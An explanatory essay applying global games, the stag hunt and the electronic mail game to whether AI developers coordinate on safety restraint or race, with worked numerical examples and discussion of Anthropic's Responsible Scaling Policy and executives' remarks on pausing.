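# Global games and the choice between restraint and racing among AI developers

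## Why might AI developers settle on either restraint or racing?

A global game is a model of a strategic choice in which each player has slightly different private information about what is at stake. Economists use such models for situations with more than one stable outcome. A bank, for example, may survive if its depositors stay calm but fail if they all expect a run. Competition between the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be another such situation. A company that keeps its safeguards, or slows down to add new ones, loses ground to its rivals. It may accept that loss only if its rivals do the same. In that case, two outcomes could be stable, one in which every company is careful because the others are, and one in which every company hurries because the others do.

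In game theory, a game has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each result is for each player. Here the players are two AI developers, and each chooses between restraint and racing. Restraint means keeping safeguards, or pausing or slowing development, despite the competitive disadvantage. Racing means dropping or weakening safeguards, or developing at full speed, to avoid falling behind. The payoffs cover whatever a developer cares about, including its own share of the harm from an accident. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its action alone, though the result can still be bad for both.

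One reason mutual racing can be an equilibrium is that the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best response whether the rival races or holds back. Both developers race, although both would do better if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival would hold back would still race to get ahead. Mutual restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as a law with penalties.

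The stag hunt is named after a story, usually credited to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together or a hare if they work alone. Each hunter goes after the stag if he expects help and settles for a hare if he doubts it. For AI developers, restraint corresponds to hunting the stag and racing to hunting the hare. A developer that expects its rival to show restraint wants to do the same, and it races only because it fears that its rival will. In this game, reassurance from the rival could be enough to prevent a race if the developer believes it.

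### A game with two developers

A single small game can cover both cases. Racing has a payoff of 0, whatever the rival does. Restraint has a payoff of θ (theta) if the rival also restrains, and θ − c if the rival races. θ, known as the fundamental in the literature on global games, is the net gain from restraint when the rival restrains too. It rises with the danger that both developers share, since safeguards are worth more when more can go wrong. The positive number c is the loss from being left behind. The table gives one developer's payoffs, with the values for θ = 4 and c = 10 in brackets; the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

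| Developer's own action | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | θ (4) | θ − c (−6) |
| Racing | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Against a restrained rival, restraint is the best response when θ is above 0. Against a racing rival, it is the best response only when θ − c is above 0, which means that θ is above c. These two comparisons divide the possible values of θ into three ranges:

- When θ is below 0, racing is best whatever the rival does, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium.
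- When θ lies between 0 and c, each developer's best response is to copy the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. This is the stag hunt.
- When θ is above c, restraint is best even against a rival that races, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

With θ = 4 and c = 10, the developers are in the middle range. If both restrain, each gets 4, and a developer that switched to racing would get 0. If both race, each gets 0, and a developer that switched to restraint would get −6. In both cases, neither developer gains by switching alone. If the danger were slight enough that θ was −2, both would race. If it were great enough that θ was 12, a developer would get 2 even from restraining alone, so both would restrain.

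In the middle range, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it puts probability p on its rival's restraint, its expected payoff from restraint is pθ + (1 − p)(θ − c), or θ − (1 − p)c. This beats the 0 from racing only if p is above 1 − θ/c, which is 0.6 in the example. (If each developer restrains with probability exactly 0.6, both are indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium, but even a tiny shift in either one's expectations breaks it.) A developer's payoff from restraint is higher by c when its rival also restrains. Economists call actions that reinforce each other in this way strategic complements.

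Racing gives a payoff of 0 in both columns, although a developer would probably rather race against a restrained rival than against one at full speed. This simplification does not change the equilibria, because best responses depend only on the difference between the two payoffs within a column. Suppose each developer also receives a benefit b whenever its rival restrains, whichever action it takes itself. In the column where the rival restrains, the payoffs become θ + b for restraint and b for racing. The difference is still θ, so every best response stays the same.

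The benefit b changes how good the outcomes are. With θ = −2, c = 10 and b = 5, mutual restraint pays 3 and mutual racing pays 0, while a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 5 and one that restrains against a racing rival gets −12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race although mutual restraint would leave both better off. Without b, mutual restraint would pay −2, so they would lose nothing by racing. Developers in the lowest range race in both cases, but whether they would do better under mutual restraint depends on b.

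### Evidence that the middle range is the relevant one

Economic theory gives a reason to expect developers to reach the middle range as danger grows. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, and further progress risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If one firm has stopped, the other weighs the proportional rise in its later profits from further progress against the added risk. If another month of work would raise those profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues; if the chance is 5 percent, it stops. So at low risk a firm keeps developing whether or not its rival stops, but at high risk it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

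The reluctance to stop alone comes from the assumption that the more advanced firm sets the level of risk for both. If the rival keeps going regardless, a firm that stops gives up profit without becoming any safer. Taken literally, this assumption also eliminates the range above c, because stopping alone would be a useless sacrifice however great the danger. A developer might find stopping alone worthwhile if it expected its own system to be the one that fails. Still, of the three ranges, the one above c is the least certain to exist.

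Two chief executives have described a situation like the middle range. In January 2026, at the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Fudenberg and Koh quote this answer. They also attribute to Dario Amodei of Anthropic the remarks that he would prefer a slowdown and that an "enforceable agreement" to slow down on both sides is very hard to get.

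The remarks do not fit together so neatly. Hassabis gave his answer on a different panel from the other two. The World Economic Forum's own transcript also names Hassabis as the speaker who "would prefer" more time, while Transformer attributes the line to Amodei. The transcript was produced by speech recognition and may contain errors, but the attribution matters little, since Amodei said in the same session that he wished the world had five to ten years. It matters more that Amodei was talking about geopolitical adversaries when he mentioned an "enforceable agreement". On his account, the hard problem lies between countries. If the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

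Transformer calls the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. An executive in either game would welcome a pause that bound everyone, and could honestly answer as Hassabis did. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rival had already slowed down and nothing obliged it to follow. Support for a universal pause doesn't show which choice it would make.

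Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*), regardless of what other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, included an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

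Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the game's notation, Anthropic is claiming that θ − c can be negative even when the danger is real. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

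The appendix makes Anthropic's conduct depend on its evidence about competitors. Suppose it has strong evidence that all competitors that have a "highly capable" frontier model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then commits to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay development and deployment until it can. On paper, this is how a player in a stag hunt responds to a restrained rival. Anthropic also commits to delay as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This commitment lasts as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. With nobody close behind, c is near zero, so Anthropic loses little by holding back. Its promise about individual safeguards is weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could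 copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The appendix contains no matching commitment for when competitors race, but that is different from a promise to race against them. When Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 in April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current text it commits to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Still, Anthropic has replaced its old unconditional promise with a conditional one, which is roughly what one would expect in the middle range.

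These clauses may soon matter in practice. Anthropic ties the phrase "highly capable" to a threshold for automated research, which it would meet if, for instance, AI-driven research doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declares the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. Whether any clause then applies depends on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell.

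The size of the sacrifice matters too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. It also announces that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei considers this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He gave a higher safety standard as the reason and denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may simply judge that θ is above c for a delay of that length. An open-ended pause would be a much larger sacrifice, and the same company could be in the middle range for that decision.

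Anthropic may also hope to influence its rivals' choices, which a game with a single simultaneous choice leaves out. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which visible safety practices attract recruits and customers and so push other companies to copy them. If he is right, c is smaller than it looks, but he is describing his own company's strategy and his main evidence is his experience of hiring. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which amounts to claiming that the range above c exists, at least for Anthropic.

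These payoffs are for one company, but a stag hunt needs two players who would each show restraint if the other did. A rival whose θ is below 0 races whatever the other developer does, so a developer whose θ is in the middle range races too.

### Two stable outcomes

Suppose both developers are in the middle range, with θ = 4 and c = 10, and both know it. Mutual restraint gives each of them 4 instead of 0, which is one reason to expect it. Racing is safer, since its payoff is certain to be 0, while restraint could bring −6. A developer that thought its rival equally likely to do either would expect −1 from restraint and would race, as it would at any θ below c/2. Past conduct might also make one outcome the obvious one to expect, just as people who cannot confer often settle on the same meeting place. These considerations can favor different outcomes. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so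 the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle which one will occur.

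## How does slight private uncertainty select one outcome?

The two outcomes coexist because both developers know θ exactly, and each knows that the other does. Each can then be certain of what its rival will do, and whichever action both expect is the best one for each to take. Real developers would have to estimate the danger from their own tests and their staff's judgment, and even careful estimates would usually differ a little. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two actions, only one equilibrium survives as the errors in the players' estimates shrink towards zero.

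Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value from −20 to 30. Neither developer sees θ, but each receives a private signal equal to θ plus an error. The two errors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If θ is 4, one developer might get a signal of 3.4 and the other a signal of 4.7. Both know how the signals arise, but each sees only its own. They then choose simultaneously between restraint and racing, with the same payoffs as before and c = 10.

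A developer with signal x knows that θ is within 1 of x, and its expected value for θ is x. It also knows that its rival's signal is within 2 of x and is more likely to be close to x than far from it. The chance that the rival's signal is more than d below x is (2 − d)²/8, for d between 0 and 2. A developer's strategy is now a rule that gives an action for every signal it might receive.

### Elimination from both ends

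A developer with a signal below 0 expects to lose from restraint even if its rival is certain to restrain, so it races whatever it believes about its rival. Economists call this range of signals a dominance region. Signals above 10 form another dominance region, where a developer restrains even if its rival is certain to race.

A developer with a signal of 0.5 would restrain if it could count on its rival to do the same. But there is a 28 percent chance that the rival's signal is below 0, in which case the rival races. Even if the rival restrains at every other signal, the developer's expected payoff from restraint is 0.5 − 10 × 0.28, or about −2.3, so it races. The same holds for every signal up to about 1.07, where the expected payoff from restraint in this best case is 0.

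Both developers can work this out, so each now knows that its rival races at any signal below 1.07. When only rivals with signals below 0 were sure to race, a developer with a signal of 1.5 had a 3 percent chance of facing one, and its expected payoff from restraint could be as high as 1.2. Now that chance is 31 percent, and the expected payoff is at most −1.6. The boundary moves up again, to 1.86.

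The same reasoning also works downward from high signals. A developer with a signal of 9.5 has a 28 percent chance of facing a rival whose signal is above 10 and who will therefore restrain no matter what. Even if the rival races at every lower signal, restraint has an expected payoff of 9.5 − 10 × 0.72, or about 2.3, so the developer restrains. The table shows how both boundaries move.

| Round | Developers race at signals below | Developers restrain at signals above |
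|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.93 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 8.14 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 7.08 |
| 9 | 4.05 | 5.95 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round rules out choices that do worse against every strategy the rival might still use. Nobody has to guess which equilibrium the rival has in mind, and the only strategy left at the end is to race below 5 and restrain above 5.

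If θ is 4, neither signal can exceed 5, so both developers race and forgo the payoff of 4 that mutual restraint would have given each.

The uncertainty helps the developers in the upper half of the middle range. If θ is 7, both signals are at least 6 and both developers restrain, although mutual racing would also be an equilibrium if they knew θ exactly. So the developers lose mutual restraint in the lower half of the middle range but avoid mutual racing in the upper half. Close to the cutoff, one can also restrain while the other races. If θ is 5.5, each developer has a 25 percent chance of a signal below 5, and the chance of such a mismatch is 37.5 percent. The range of θ where this can happen narrows as the errors get smaller.

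### Why the boundaries meet at c/2

Suppose the rival restrains when its signal is above some cutoff k and races when it is below, and a developer's own signal is exactly k. The rival's signal is above k if the rival's error is larger than the developer's. Both errors come from the same distribution, and because every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, a signal of k is no evidence of whether the developer's own error was high or low. The rival's signal is therefore as likely to be above k as below it, so the rival restrains with probability 1/2.

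The expected payoff from restraint at the cutoff is then k − c/2. If this were negative, a developer with a slightly higher signal would also prefer to race, so the lower boundary would keep rising. If it were positive, the upper boundary would keep falling. Both boundaries can stop only at k = c/2, where this payoff is zero.

This result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. *Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), presents van Damme and Carlsson's example with errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. For a developer with signal x, the probability that its rival's signal is below k becomes Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At x = k this is Φ(0), which is again 1/2. In the survey's version, c = 1 and each of the two players invests when its signal is above 1/2.

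Developers don't have to go through all those rounds of reasoning, because Morris and Shin point out that a much cruder procedure leads to the same choice. A developer takes its signal as its estimate of θ, supposes that its rival is equally likely to restrain or race, and picks the better action. This belief about the rival is wrong at most signals; at a signal of 4.5, for example, the rival is more likely than not to race. But the mistake never changes the decision, because a correct belief would only strengthen the case for racing below the cutoff and for restraint above it.

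### Risk dominance

This crude procedure also defines the risk-dominant action in a symmetric two-player game, which is the best action against a rival thought equally likely to choose either one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1988 as part of a general theory of choosing among equilibria. Racing is the risk-dominant action in the example with θ = 4 and c = 10.

Another measure of risk dominance is what a developer loses if it alone departs from each equilibrium. It loses θ by leaving mutual restraint and c − θ by leaving mutual racing. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger product of the two developers' losses. Here the products are 4 × 4 = 16 for restraint and 6 × 6 = 36 for racing, so racing is risk-dominant.

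The 1993 theorem also covers players whose stakes differ. Suppose c is 10 for both developers, but one has a θ of 7 and the other a θ of 4, and both know about this gap. The products are 7 × 4 = 28 for restraint and 3 × 6 = 18 for racing, so both restrain when the errors are tiny. The less worried developer would have raced against a rival just like itself, but it restrains here because it can count on the more worried one to restrain. When c is the same for both and both are in the middle range, tiny errors lead both to restrain if the average of their two θs is above c/2 and to race if it is below.

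Many theorists would still expect sensible players to settle on the equilibrium that both prefer. Harsanyi and Selten ranked this criterion above risk dominance, though they had doubts about the justification. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) respond with the example of a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both of you would be better off if both accepted, but van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after discussing it with each other. The bet is worth taking only if the other person is more than 90 percent likely to accept, and you might reasonably be less sure than that.

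The bet supports the idea that risk matters, but it doesn't show that the dividing line is at even odds. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume a particular way that players form their first expectations. In the global game, the even odds follow from how the players get their information, which gives risk dominance a firmer basis, at least for players who reason as the model requires.

Morris and Shin treat the result as a benchmark for players who cannot communicate and have no lasting relationship. Talk alone may improve on it. If a developer that races gets nothing from its rival's restraint, both can report their signals truthfully in equilibrium and restrain whenever this is better for both. In the extended version of the game, however, even a developer that races gets a benefit b from its rival's restraint, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Full honesty then breaks down, though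 talk that reveals part of the truth may still help.

### Why the size of the errors matters so little

The original pair of equilibria does not gradually return as the signals become more accurate. If the errors lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the first step moves the lower boundary from 0 to only 0.16, and the boundary takes about 70 rounds to get past 4, compared with 9 before. It still ends up at 5, because for a developer at the cutoff, the chance that its rival's error is larger than its own is 1/2, whatever the size of the errors.

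Both equilibria return only when the errors are exactly zero. The developers then have the same signal and know it, so each is certain which side of a cutoff the rival's signal is on.

Even when errors are tiny, a developer can be affected by the dominance region while being certain that its rival has no reason of its own to race. Suppose that θ is 4, both signals are very close to 4, and the largest possible error is 0.01. Both developers know that θ is above 0, and each knows that the other knows. But each further step of knowledge about the other's knowledge has to allow for another gap of up to 0.02 between the two signals. This chain holds for about 200 steps and then fails, and it fails at some point for any error above zero. Morris and Shin (1998) make the same calculation for financial speculators in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*.

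In the elimination argument, a doubt 200 steps removed can affect a developer's decision even though no developer reacts directly to a remote danger. A developer at 4 worries about a rival just below 4, which worries about a rival just below that, and so on down to 0. Each of these worries involves a substantial probability. The argument requires every developer along the way to reason correctly and expect the same of the others, which is a demanding assumption over 200 steps.

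### Many players

The currency paper extended the method from two players to a large crowd. A government defends a fixed exchange rate, and speculators can bet against it by borrowing the currency and selling it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply. The bet pays off only if enough speculators join in to make the government abandon the fixed rate. If the economy is weak enough, the government abandons the rate even without an attack. If the economy is strong enough, the currency would fall so little that speculators would lose money even if an attack succeeded. Between these extremes, an attack succeeds if the speculators expect one.

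Morris and Shin objected that this account did not explain when an attack would occur. They write that, by most accounts, European currencies had been vulnerable for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. If each speculator has a slightly noisy signal of the economy's strength, speculators attack only when that strength is below a single critical level.

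A single critical level also makes it possible to predict the effect of a policy. Suppose a new rule reduces the developers' cost of being left behind from 10 to 6 while θ stays at 4. If both developers know θ exactly, both outcomes remain possible because θ is still in the middle range. In the global game, the critical level falls from 5 to 3, so both developers switch from racing to restraint.

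Morris and Shin's later survey shows that a player at the cutoff should regard every possible share of players on either side as equally likely. If the government gives up once a share a of the speculators attack, the chance of success is therefore 1 − a, and the currency's fall has to exceed the trading cost divided by 1 − a. This is twice the cost if half of the speculators are enough, but five times the cost if it takes 80 percent of them. To locate the critical level when errors are tiny, their 1998 paper instead assumed that a speculator at the cutoff sees even odds of the government giving up, so its conclusion that speculators attack if the fall exceeds twice the cost needs correcting. The speculators' combined wealth also matters even when their signals are very accurate, which the 1998 paper denied, because wealthier speculators can make the government give up with a smaller share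 of their number.

The number of others who have to join in matters just as much for AI developers. Suppose there are n developers, and restraint yields θ if all the others restrain but θ − c if even one of them races. A developer at the cutoff doesn't know where its own error ranks among the n errors, so each rank is equally likely. The number of others with higher signals, who restrain, is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1, so the chance that all of them restrain is 1/n.

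The expected payoff from restraint at the cutoff is θ − c(1 − 1/n), which is zero when θ = c(n − 1)/n. The cutoff is 0.5c for two developers, as before, 0.8c for five, and 0.9c for ten. If c = 10 and θ = 7, developers would choose restraint in a group of three, where the cutoff is 6.7, but would race in a group of four, where it is 7.5.

These cutoffs follow from a general result in van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts, where the hunters are unsure how much the hares are worth. If the hunt needs all five hunters, they abandon it once the hares are worth more than a fifth of each hunter's share of the stag. With evenly spread prior beliefs, the result holds as long as the errors are small enough to keep signals in the middle range away from the edges of what is possible.

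Restraint is so hard for a large group because it requires unanimity. With five developers, the cutoff would be 0.6c if restraint by three of the other four were enough, and 0.4c if two were enough. If the loss grew in proportion to the share of others that race, the cutoff would be 0.5c for a group of any size. An agreement that still works after one or two defections is therefore much easier to sustain in this model than one that requires everyone to comply.

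With more than two players, the global game and risk dominance give different cutoffs. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, an outside observer predicts each player's choice separately. For five developers who need unanimity, the observer gives each one a probability of θ/c of restraint, so the chance that the other four all restrain is (θ/c)⁴. Restraint is then risk-dominant above about 0.72c, while the global game's cutoff is 0.8c. If each of the other four instead had an independent 50 percent chance of restraint, all four would restrain only one time in 16, and the cutoff would be about 0.94c. Van Damme and Carlsson trace such differences to different assumptions about how closely the players' beliefs and actions are linked. In a global game they are linked because everyone's signal depends on the same θ.

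### What the argument assumes

The elimination argument needs the actions to be strategic complements, because otherwise the boundaries might not keep moving in the same direction. Morris and Shin show that a weaker condition guarantees a single cutoff equilibrium if the errors are sufficiently regular. That condition does not rule out other equilibria, in which players switch back and forth between actions as their signals rise.

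There must also be some chance, however small, that θ falls in each dominance region, because the elimination begins there. If θ could never be high enough for a developer to restrain alone, the argument from below would still work, and developers would still race at signals below c/2. But nothing would rule out racing above c/2 as well, since a developer that expected its rival to race at every signal would do the same. So only the prediction of restraint depends on the upper region. *Racing to Ruin* suggested that this region may not exist for AI developers, and whether it does depends more on the industry than on the theory. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) extends the method to a wider class of games and likewise requires only one dominance region.

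The uncertainty also has to concern something the developers have in common. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a different stag hunt, in which each hunter may independently come across a tempting hare. Similarly, suppose each of five developers independently had a 1 percent chance of having a private reason to race. A developer without such a reason would put the chance that none of the other four had one at about 96 percent. Mutual restraint would then remain an equilibrium for any θ above about 0.04c, compared with a cutoff of 0.8c in the global game, though mutual racing would also remain possible. Independent doubts do not build on one another because a developer learns nothing about its rivals from having no reason to race. In a global game, a developer whose signal is close to the racing zone can infer that its rivals' signals are probably close to it too. Van Damme and Carlsson think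 the choice between the two models has to depend on the situation.

The even odds at the cutoff depend on a diffuse prior, under which no value of θ seems more likely than another before the signals arrive. If developers expected a θ near 4, one with a signal of 6 would suspect that its signal was too high and that its rival's was lower. The prior matters less as the private signals become more accurate. Morris and Shin prove that, as the errors shrink, the cutoff under any smooth prior that gives every value some weight approaches the cutoff under a diffuse prior. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends uniqueness to games with any number of players and actions, but in those games the surviving outcome may depend on the exact form of the errors. Public information about θ can also shift the cutoff or bring back more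 than one equilibrium if it is accurate compared with the developers' private signals.

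## Why must a rival's commitment be common knowledge?

The developers in the global game cannot talk to each other. If they could, a few private assurances might seem enough to restore mutual restraint.

A developer in the middle range restrains only if it believes its rival will restrain with a probability of at least p = 1 − θ/c, which is 0.6 when θ = 4 and c = 10. The rival needs the same confidence in the developer, so neither can predict the other's choice without considering what the other expects it to do. Beliefs about what a rival believes are called higher-order beliefs. Suppose the developer's chief executive privately tells the rival's, "We will pause if you do." The rival now knows the developer's intention, but the developer doesn't know whether the rival believed it. If the developer doubts this enough, it will race. A rival that suspects such doubt may race too, even though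 it believed the promise.

This worry would disappear if the assurance were common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private messages can, in one sense, come very close to common knowledge without removing the worry at all.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players exchange electronic messages that are occasionally lost. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) tell it as a story about two generals who want to attack together or not at all. The story works equally well with two developers, A and B, that want to pause together.

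A runs tests that show whether the danger is slight or serious, which are equally likely. If it is slight, θ is −2 and racing is best whatever the rival does. If it is serious, θ is 4. The cost of being left behind is 10 in both cases. B has no tests of its own. When the danger is serious, A's computer sends B a message that proposes a pause. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message fails to arrive, which happens to each one with probability ε. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent and then chooses between restraint and racing. With ε = 0.01, the possible histories begin like this:

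| Sent by A | Sent by B | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The danger is slight, so A sends nothing | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | A's proposal fails to arrive | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | B's confirmation fails to arrive | 0.495% |
| 2 | 1 | A's second message fails to arrive | 0.490% |

If the danger is slight, A races. If B has heard nothing, it can't tell the first row from the second, but the first is 100 times as likely, so B races too.

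Suppose A has sent its proposal and had no reply. Either the proposal failed to arrive, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the proposal failed is therefore ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε), or 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half for any ε above zero. If the proposal failed, B has heard nothing and races, so A can give B's restraint a probability of at most 0.497. This is below the 0.6 that A needs, so A races even though it knows that the danger is serious.

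If B has confirmed once and heard nothing more, its confirmation has probably failed. A races when it gets no confirmation, so B races too. The same reasoning applies to A after it has sent two messages, then to B after two, and so on. By induction, restraint never starts, however many confirmations arrive. On average, 99 messages get through before one fails. By then both developers know that the danger is serious, and each knows that the other knows, through dozens of further steps, but they still race.

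The induction works only if p is above 1/2. If θ were 7 when the danger is serious, p would be 0.3, and a developer without a reply could still assign a probability of 0.497 to its rival's restraint, which is enough for it to restrain too. Mutual restraint would then still be an equilibrium, in which A restrains whenever the danger is serious and B restrains once it has received a single message.

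Since p is 1 − θ/c, it exceeds 1/2 exactly when θ is below c/2, which is also the cutoff in the global game. The models share this cutoff because both leave a player with about even odds, in the electronic mail game over which of two messages failed and in the global game over whose error is larger. Above c/2, the global game rules out mutual racing. The electronic mail game doesn't, because A's tests can reveal a danger so slight that racing is best regardless of what the other player does, but never one so great that restraint is, so there is no starting point for eliminating racing.

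Better communication technology can undermine mutual restraint. Suppose serious danger was 99 percent likely from the start and the developers had no way to communicate. If A restrained whenever the danger was serious, B would expect 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 12, or about 3.8, from restraint, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. If the developers instead had a mail system that lost one message in 10,000, B would become 99 percent sure that the danger was slight when it heard nothing, because a serious danger would almost certainly have produced a message. B would therefore race, which would start the induction.

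### Fewer confirmations, better coordination

Morris and Shin remark that the generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to communicate this way. They compare it with a simpler system in which A sends one message and B does not reply. A has no reason to treat silence as evidence that its message was lost. It is 99 percent sure that the message arrived, well above the 60 percent it needs, so it restrains, and B restrains if it receives the message. When the danger is serious, both restrain 99 percent of the time.

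A neutral mediator can have the same effect. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players directly, so neither depends on hearing from the other. If the mediator's notice to each developer failed to arrive with independent probability ε, a developer that received one would be 1 − ε sure that its rival had too. With θ = 4 and c = 10, mutual restraint would be possible as long as each notice had less than a 40 percent chance of being lost.

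So the failure depends on how the developers communicate, and someone who could design the channel might avoid it. But it isn't limited to automatic replies. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) finds that it persists when messages are timed more realistically, and that it can also arise among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. For five AI developers, a series of meetings that each include only some of them may therefore be a poor substitute for one meeting that all five attend.

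Timing can cause the same problem even if every message arrives. Suppose A's message reaches B either at once or a day later, with equal probability, and neither can tell which. Each developer gets a payoff of 4 for each day of joint restraint and −6 for each day it restrains itself alone. If B plans to pause some number of days after it receives the message, A doesn't know on the first possible day whether B has started. A's expected payoff from pausing that day is −1, so it waits one more day to be sure. B reasons in the same way about A. Each will pause only after the other has, so in the only equilibrium neither ever pauses. A calendar date that both know would solve this problem, because neither would have to time its pause by the arrival of a message.

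### Common p-belief

These examples suggest that the developers need less than common knowledge, but that a long finite chain of "A knows that B knows" is not enough. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found the approximation that works, common p-belief. It keeps the endless chain of common knowledge but requires only a probability of at least p, rather than certainty, at each level. Each player believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that all the others do too, and so on without end.

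One of their results concerns strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by deviating alone. If such an equilibrium exists when the payoffs are common knowledge, it still exists for some p below 1 when the payoffs are only common p-belief. For developers that both know the danger is serious, the p required for mutual restraint is again 1 − θ/c. When the single message arrives, the danger becomes common 0.99-belief. In the electronic mail game, as Morris and Shin show, the danger is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Each further confirmation adds one level to the chain, but the next level still fails.

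Monderer and Samet replaced the infinitely many levels of belief, which nobody could check one by one, with a single test. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

This explains why public events are powerful. *Common Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one student then announces it to the room, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but everyone who hears the announcement can see the others hearing it. The announcement is p-evident, with p close to 1. A private assurance lacks this property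 however many times the two sides confirm it, because whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived.

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, extended the theorem to signals that can take any value, like those in a global game, and showed that small errors can destroy common p-belief for every p above 1/2. This happens in the earlier example, where θ is 4, errors range from −1 to 1 and p is 0.6. A developer with a signal of 4 is certain that θ is above 0. But a developer needs a signal about 0.21 above a given level to be 60 percent sure that its rival's signal is above that level. The required signal rises by that amount at every link, so it passes 4 before the twentieth link.

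When p is below 1/2, common p-belief is much harder to destroy. Morris and Shin report a bound for two players who share the same prior beliefs. If a fact is true with probability 1 − δ, it is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), no matter how the players receive their information. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that both developers will learn of a serious danger. If θ is then 7, p is 0.3 and the bound is 98.25 percent. Mutual restraint is therefore still an equilibrium in nearly all such cases, even if communication is bad. The need for a public event is greatest when θ is below c/2, where restraint is good for both developers but risky for each.

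### Which commitments need it

This argument assumes that the developers remain free to race after the messages are sent. Morris and Shin point out that the problem disappears if the generals can bind themselves beforehand or simply follow orders. A law could oblige A to restrain whenever its tests find serious danger, and B to restrain whenever it has received A's proposal. Both would then restrain in 99 percent of serious cases, even with the same mail system that previously kept them from coordinating.

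If only A binds itself, restraint is B's best response as long as B believes with probability at least p that A can't race. B no longer has to consider what A believes about B. Those beliefs still matter to A beforehand, since A will want to bind itself only if it is confident that B will notice the commitment and believe it.

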